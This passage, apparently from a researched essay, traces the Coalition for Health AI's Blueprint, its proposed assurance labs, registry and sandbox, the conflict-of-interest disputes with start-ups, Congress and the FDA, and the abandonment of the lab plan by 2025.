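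To estimate a sensitivity of 80% to within ten points, the developers would need roughly 60 American Samoan cases, and therefore about 1,200 American Samoan patients. With the same mix of patients, that would take around three million records, which few hospitals could supply alone. In November 2022, *The Algorithmically Underserved Need Our Attention*, by Halamka, Shah and colleagues, recommended networks in which partners share large collections of de-identified records.

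That article describes two other underserved groups: patients with no electronic records, such as those whose doctors still use paper, and patients for whom a good model goes unused because it works less well for somebody else. It calls the second case "sacrificing the good in pursuit of the perfect" and gives the example of the Pooled Cohort Equation, a standard formula for cardiovascular risk. Doctors still use the formula for 260 million Americans even though it works badly for 40 million others. The article proposes warning users about likely errors in particular groups.

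This is a reasonable position for a tool that helps most patients, but it could widen the gap in care even if nobody is worse off than before. After such a warning, the American Samoan patient's doctor must do without the tool while other patients benefit from it. Whether that is unfair depends on the comparison one makes. CHAI's analogy with non-inferiority trials supports comparing the patient's care with their own earlier care, while its definition of bias supports comparing it with other patients' care. The Blueprint mentions that hospitals may withhold such a model or restrict it to the population in which it performs well, but gives no rule for deciding.

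### An agreement without thresholds

CHAI's members had agreed on what hospitals and developers should examine, but mostly not on how to measure it or what result would be good enough. A hospital trying to judge a sepsis alert, for example, would face this gap.

| Hospital's question | What CHAI agreed | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Is the alert accurate enough? | Validate it for its intended use, under local conditions | The definition of sepsis and the minimum sensitivity |
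| Does it interrupt staff too often? | Let users help assess it, and keep non-urgent alerts unobtrusive | An acceptable number of false alarms |
| Does it work for every group? | Check repeatedly for differences | The measure of fairness and the largest tolerable gap |
| When should we switch it off? | Plan the response in advance | The fall in performance that should trigger it |

CHAI left many of these open questions to a future "assurance standards guide", which was to define, among other things, how to measure safety and usability and who should measure them.

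CHAI had good reasons to avoid numbers in a first document. It wanted an approach that would cover diagnosis and prognosis in fields from cancer to cardiology, and no single false-alarm rate suits them all. It also argued that nobody could completely specify the right fairness measures in advance for every setting. A tool can pass the calibration test that Obermeyer's team used and still find a smaller share of the sick patients in one group than in another.

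Even so, a hospital could fairly object that the Blueprint was too general to apply. A buyer could not have used it to reject Epic's model, for example. General wording also makes it easier for competitors to agree, because a company can endorse fairness without knowing whether its own product is fair. Legal commentary on LexBlog sensibly suggested that health systems consider the Blueprint's principles when updating their AI policies and watch for the draft standards guide, which implies that the principles alone were not enough. *Operationalizing trustworthy artificial intelligence in clinical and operational workflows* (2026) reports that health systems still struggle to turn abstract principles into practice, so the difficulty was not unique to CHAI.

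The founders replied that the Blueprint was only a first step. Halamka and Cerrato anticipated the question of whether anyone needed another set of guidelines, and answered, as the Blueprint had, that the existing ones left a gap. Pencina called the Blueprint a "living document", and CHAI promised technical guidance to follow. The National Academy of Medicine would write a general code of conduct for AI in health, and CHAI would work out how to apply it. In June 2023 Anderson told Healthcare Innovation that the coalition was building specific technical guides over "the next six to 10 months", with metrics for problems like bias and declining performance. He also said that large language models would need different checks from the predictive models doctors were used to, and that nobody yet knew the right way to control their false statements.

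The guides came later than planned. Halamka, Shah and colleagues had listed assurance standards and a technical implementation guide among CHAI's aims for 2023. The Coalition for Health AI's *Assurance Standards Guide* (2024) dates its first draft to 8 May 2024, and Healthcare Dive reported that CHAI then opened a public draft, with a checklist for developers and hospitals, to 60 days of comment. A version from March 2025 is titled *Responsible AI Guide*.

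Shortly before the public draft appeared, Anderson told the NIH Collaboratory that CHAI's members were in "violent agreement" about concepts like fairness and transparency, but still lacked the technical detail a software developer would need. Five new working groups had started on the definitions and metrics three weeks earlier and planned to publish a first draft in October 2024.

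## Who was to test the tools, and could the coalition be independent of its members?

In the Blueprint, CHAI assigned the finished metrics to assurance labs, which would use them to test clinical AI tools against shared standards. Hospitals could also submit their own procedures for using AI. Large medical centres might already have the resources for such work, but small and rural hospitals might not, so CHAI paired the labs with an advisory service. It did not want a patient's access to trustworthy AI to depend on "where they live".

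### Labs, registries and sandboxes

Because many hospitals were losing money, CHAI advised them to start by asking what a tool was worth. A hospital could simulate several days of care with the model running, then work out which tasks the alerts would create and who would do them. At Michigan, this exercise might have revealed the burden of false sepsis alarms in advance.

CHAI also proposed a registry of AI tools modelled on ClinicalTrials.gov, the US government's public database of clinical trials. Doctors could use it to check whether developers had built an algorithm with data from patients like theirs, and patients could look up the tools their hospital used. Anderson told Healthcare Innovation that he might look up the models at Mass General Brigham, a Boston health system, and discuss with his doctor which ones he wanted used on him. When the interviewer objected that this would take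 some sophistication, Anderson agreed and admitted that ClinicalTrials.gov was not easy to navigate.

The third proposal was a sandbox, a closed environment for testing models. Hospitals would put their data in a standard format, and privacy-preserving software could let a vendor's model run on the data without the hospital handing over the data or the vendor handing over the model. Ready-made legal agreements with checkboxes would shorten negotiations. Every lab would report its results in the same format so the registry could display them. But CHAI accepted that some performance figures might be visible "only to certain users", especially early on, and did not say which ones. If patients and small hospitals were not among them, the registry would be much less useful to the people who most needed it.

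### Clinical laboratories and electrical devices

Anderson said the inspiration for the labs was the White House's AI Bill of Rights, which called for independent third parties to evaluate AI systems. When asked for a precedent, he named the CLIA certification of clinical laboratories and the "underwriting labs for electrical devices", by which he presumably meant Underwriters Laboratories.

Under CLIA, the federal government certifies laboratories that test patients' samples. This is a good model for checking a hospital's procedures, because the inspector examines an organisation that has to do the same work properly every day, but a poorer one for testing a vendor's product. CLIA also has the force of law, which CHAI's labs would have lacked. Certification does not make all laboratories equally good, either. Fox reports in *House Health Subcommittee grills FDA leaders over med device missteps*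 that Jeff Shuren, who ran the FDA's device centre, told a House hearing in May 2024 that a cancer patient's chance of the right treatment depended more on the choice of laboratory than on the tumour's biology. Shuren was defending a rule that gave the FDA more control over such tests, so he had a reason to stress the bad ones.

Underwriters Laboratories, a private organisation that tests devices against published safety standards, is closer to what CHAI had in mind for products. But a kettle that passes will work much the same in any kitchen, whereas the accuracy of Epic's sepsis model depended on the hospital. The next hospital could therefore learn fairly little from a pass at one lab, which is why CHAI wanted local validation as well. Several of the likely hosts for assurance labs also built algorithms, so they were less independent than a testing company with no product of its own to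 protect.

In a short passage on independence in the Blueprint, CHAI required labs to have no conflicts of interest and to set minimum requirements without picking "winners" or "losers". The passage does not define a conflict of interest or say who would check for one.

Even if no developer owned a lab, there would have been a second conflict of interest, because a lab could grade a model it had helped to repair. Anderson expected the labs to offer services such as "bias remediation", and the Blueprint combined testing with consulting.

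### Patients, small hospitals and device makers

Large academic hospitals and technology companies led the work, but Anderson said in 2023 that CHAI had deliberately included community activists and people from patient and family advocacy councils. He did not name them, and the eleven founding members of April 2023 included no patient group or small or rural hospital. Patients may well have influenced the meetings, but there is little evidence of what they asked for or changed.

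Patients' role is better documented from March 2024, when the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) announced a partnership with the National Health Council, an advocacy organisation for people with chronic diseases and disabilities. The council would urge its network to join every CHAI working group. CHAI also created an advisory board for patients and communities. One of its two chairs was Garth Graham, who led health care and public health at Google and YouTube, an odd choice for a board meant to balance industry's influence.

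There is less on record about small hospitals. Anderson said in March 2024 that small rural health systems could become assurance labs themselves, and that CHAI would otherwise give its members toolkits for adapting AI to their own patients. That October, members were still asking how poorly resourced organisations would get access to the labs' findings.

Orr-Ewing (2025), CHAI's director of strategy and policy, broke down the membership in slides dated January 2025, which must come from a year later because they describe events of June 2025. CHAI then had 5,000 members, and 75% of them called themselves "industry". About a quarter of those, or some 900, were start-ups. Patient groups and professional organisations together numbered just over 100, or about 2%. These figures don't measure influence, but they make it difficult to present CHAI as mainly a forum for hospitals and patients.

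Device makers and insurers had a different complaint, and Anderson acknowledged in June 2023 that the Blueprint concentrated on health systems, paid only a little attention to insurers and needed more examples for both industries. At the May 2024 hearing, Shuren said the FDA had told CHAI to include more of the medical technology industry.

### Competitors as examiners

When CHAI became a nonprofit in March 2024, Halamka chaired the board and Anderson became chief executive. The board had seven voting directors and two non-voting federal liaisons: Troy Tazbaz of the FDA and Micky Tripathi, the national coordinator for health information technology. CHAI was to oversee a national network of testing labs at Duke, Mayo Clinic, Stanford and other members, according to Duke University's *Formation of Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) as a Nonprofit*.

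Within a week, Reader (2024) reported a backlash from start-ups and their investors. Julie Yoo, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, pointed out that several of the proposed reviewers ran AI incubators, whose products could compete directly with the ones under review. Punit Soni, whose company Suki AI makes software that reduces doctors' paperwork, warned of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the body meant to regulate it. Both had a commercial interest in lighter scrutiny of start-ups, but that does not make Yoo's point wrong. Halamka himself expected major universities to host the labs. He said that month that Mayo's own lab tested both commercial algorithms and ones Mayo had developed, Fox later recalled in *Republicans want changes from HHS on AI assurance labs*.

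Writing the standards raised a similar problem. CHAI's first working group as a nonprofit was to develop metrics for testing generative AI. One of its leaders, Zachary Lipton, was the chief technology officer of Abridge, which sells generative AI to health systems. He knew how such products worked, but he also had an interest in how hard the test would be. The other leader, Karandeep Singh, had shown that he was willing to publish bad results about a widely used product when he helped expose the weakness of Epic's sepsis model.

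CHAI's main defence was that rivals needed a neutral place to agree on standards. Anderson called it a "precompetitive space" in which Google and Microsoft sat next to each other, and he urged start-ups to join if they wanted a say. This argument is reasonable for the standards, since each company has a reason to resist a rule that favours another, but it is weaker for a rule that suits all the large members and burdens everyone else. It also depends on outsiders doing the testing, but the plan placed the labs inside member organisations.

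Shamim Nemati, a professor of medicine at the University of California San Diego, told Reader he would prefer government-regulated trials at many sites. Anderson replied that the labs would cost less because they would test models on retrospective data. That would save money, but Halamka and Pencina had earlier cited the FDA's reliance on retrospective studies as a weakness.

### Congress and the FDA in 2024

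At the May hearing, Representative Mariannette Miller-Meeks, an Iowa Republican, asked whether the FDA would outsource certification to CHAI. She noted that Google and Microsoft were founding members and said that Mayo Clinic had more than 200 AI deployments. She said the arrangement did not "pass the smell test". Shuren answered that CHAI did not review applications for the FDA. "They don't work for us, and we don't work for them," he said. But he also told the committee that the FDA would never have the resources to review every AI product. He said some form of third-party certification would be necessary and would require help from Congress.

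Republican lawmakers wrote to the FDA on 18 June, warning it against outsourcing its work to groups that did not ensure small businesses "a place in their governance". Pencina told Fierce Healthcare that the statement was false, and that large technology companies held only one of the board's seven votes. His count is correct if it includes only Microsoft's Eric Horvitz. But the objection had always concerned developers in general, including hospitals. Halamka and Pencina came from health systems that developed their own algorithms, and Saria was president of an AI company.

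Both federal liaisons left the board that summer. Tripathi said his new post as the health department's chief AI officer could create conflicts, and that his departure was no reflection on CHAI. The FDA said it no longer needed to be involved at that level. Late that year, four Republicans, including Miller-Meeks, wrote to Tripathi that they were "particularly troubled" by the idea of fee-based labs made up of competing companies.

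### The end of the lab plan

CHAI had already begun to miss its own deadlines. The dates below come mainly from Reader and from Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs*.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| December 2023 | CHAI's leaders proposed a national network of labs in the medical journal *JAMA* |
| March 2024 | CHAI promised to help set up labs by the end of the summer; 30 health systems were preparing |
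| October 2024 | Members discussed who would pay and how labs would disclose conflicts; Anderson was telling reporters that two labs would be running by the end of the year |
| Early 2025 | The plan collapsed, without an announcement |
| May 2025 | CHAI announced a test of heart failure models with the company BeeKeeper AI and two medical schools |
| June 2025 | Anderson told members that the labs were "not dead"; CHAI introduced "assurance resource providers" |

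The BeeKeeper project was probably the closest CHAI came to an assurance lab. The medical schools at Mount Sinai and Morehouse supplied patient data without identifying details, and different vendors' algorithms could run on the data inside BeeKeeper's secure platform. Most of the other assurance resource providers were companies that help hospitals monitor the AI they already use.

Anderson later called the labs a misstep. He told Fierce Healthcare that CHAI had assumed doctors and nurses most wanted tools checked before purchase, but they cared more about monitoring afterwards. One well-resourced hospital was spending millions of dollars a year to oversee a handful of models. If his account is right, the labs failed for lack of demand, before anyone had settled whether they could be independent.

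The change did not remove the conflict of interest. One start-up said that some companies shared revenue with CHAI instead of paying a membership fee, on terms that CHAI has not disclosed. If so, CHAI had a financial interest in the success of partner companies that it was presenting to hospitals as vetted. In February 2026 CHAI told the providers to stop describing themselves as certified by CHAI and began to rebrand the programme.

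### A "regulatory cartel"

In October 2025, deputy health secretary Jim O'Neill and FDA commissioner Marty Makary attacked CHAI in the Washington Examiner's *Harnessing AI to make America healthy again*. They wrote that the Biden administration had given CHAI and its "Big Tech backers" the power to regulate start-ups, and they refused to make taxpayers fund assurance labs. CHAI had abandoned the labs most of a year earlier. Their mistake is understandable, because CHAI had never clearly announced the change, and that same month Becker's Hospital Review's *Tensions rise over health AI oversight and regulation* still credited CHAI with two labs.

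Health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. then warned on X of a "regulatory cartel". Anderson replied in a letter to members that CHAI had "no regulatory mission or role". Anderson was right on the legal point, and O'Neill himself had told Politico that CHAI had no regulatory authority.

The officials had a better case on informal pressure. O'Neill said he had heard that start-ups felt they needed to join CHAI, and he argued that nobody should feel compelled to submit work to competitors. CHAI had said in the Blueprint that it hoped to create a "fear of missing out". The previous administration had also done more than observe. A deputy health secretary announced a national network of assurance labs in September 2024, although Anderson said he did not know what the announcement meant.

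In Gizmodo's *Inside the AI Healthcare Coalition That the Trump Admin Hates*, Anderson said that 700 of CHAI's 3,000 members were start-ups, which joined to learn what customers wanted. He also said that each company had only one seat in a working group. However, founding partners such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft also had a guaranteed seat on an advisory board that reported to the directors. Microsoft and Amazon left CHAI after the administration's criticism, and Horvitz resigned from the board.

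CHAI continued to work on the registry, in the form of public "model cards" that vendors fill in without revealing trade secrets. It also moved into public health, launching PULSE in July 2026, a programme to help public health agencies adopt generative AI. OpenAI and Anthropic donated licences for up to 2,000 users, according to PYMNTS's *Coalition Launches National Initiative to Test and Scale Health AI* (2026), so companies with products to sell were again supporting the drafting of best practices.

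Hughes (2026) reported in *CHAI's CEO on how state AI sandboxes could fill the evidence gap* that by December 2026, Anderson considered the lack of proof that the tools work a bigger obstacle than policy. Federal regulation had stalled, and states were setting up their own sandboxes. A state sandbox usually lets a company try a product in practice under supervision and relaxed rules, whereas the Blueprint's sandbox was a technical platform for running models on hospitals' data.
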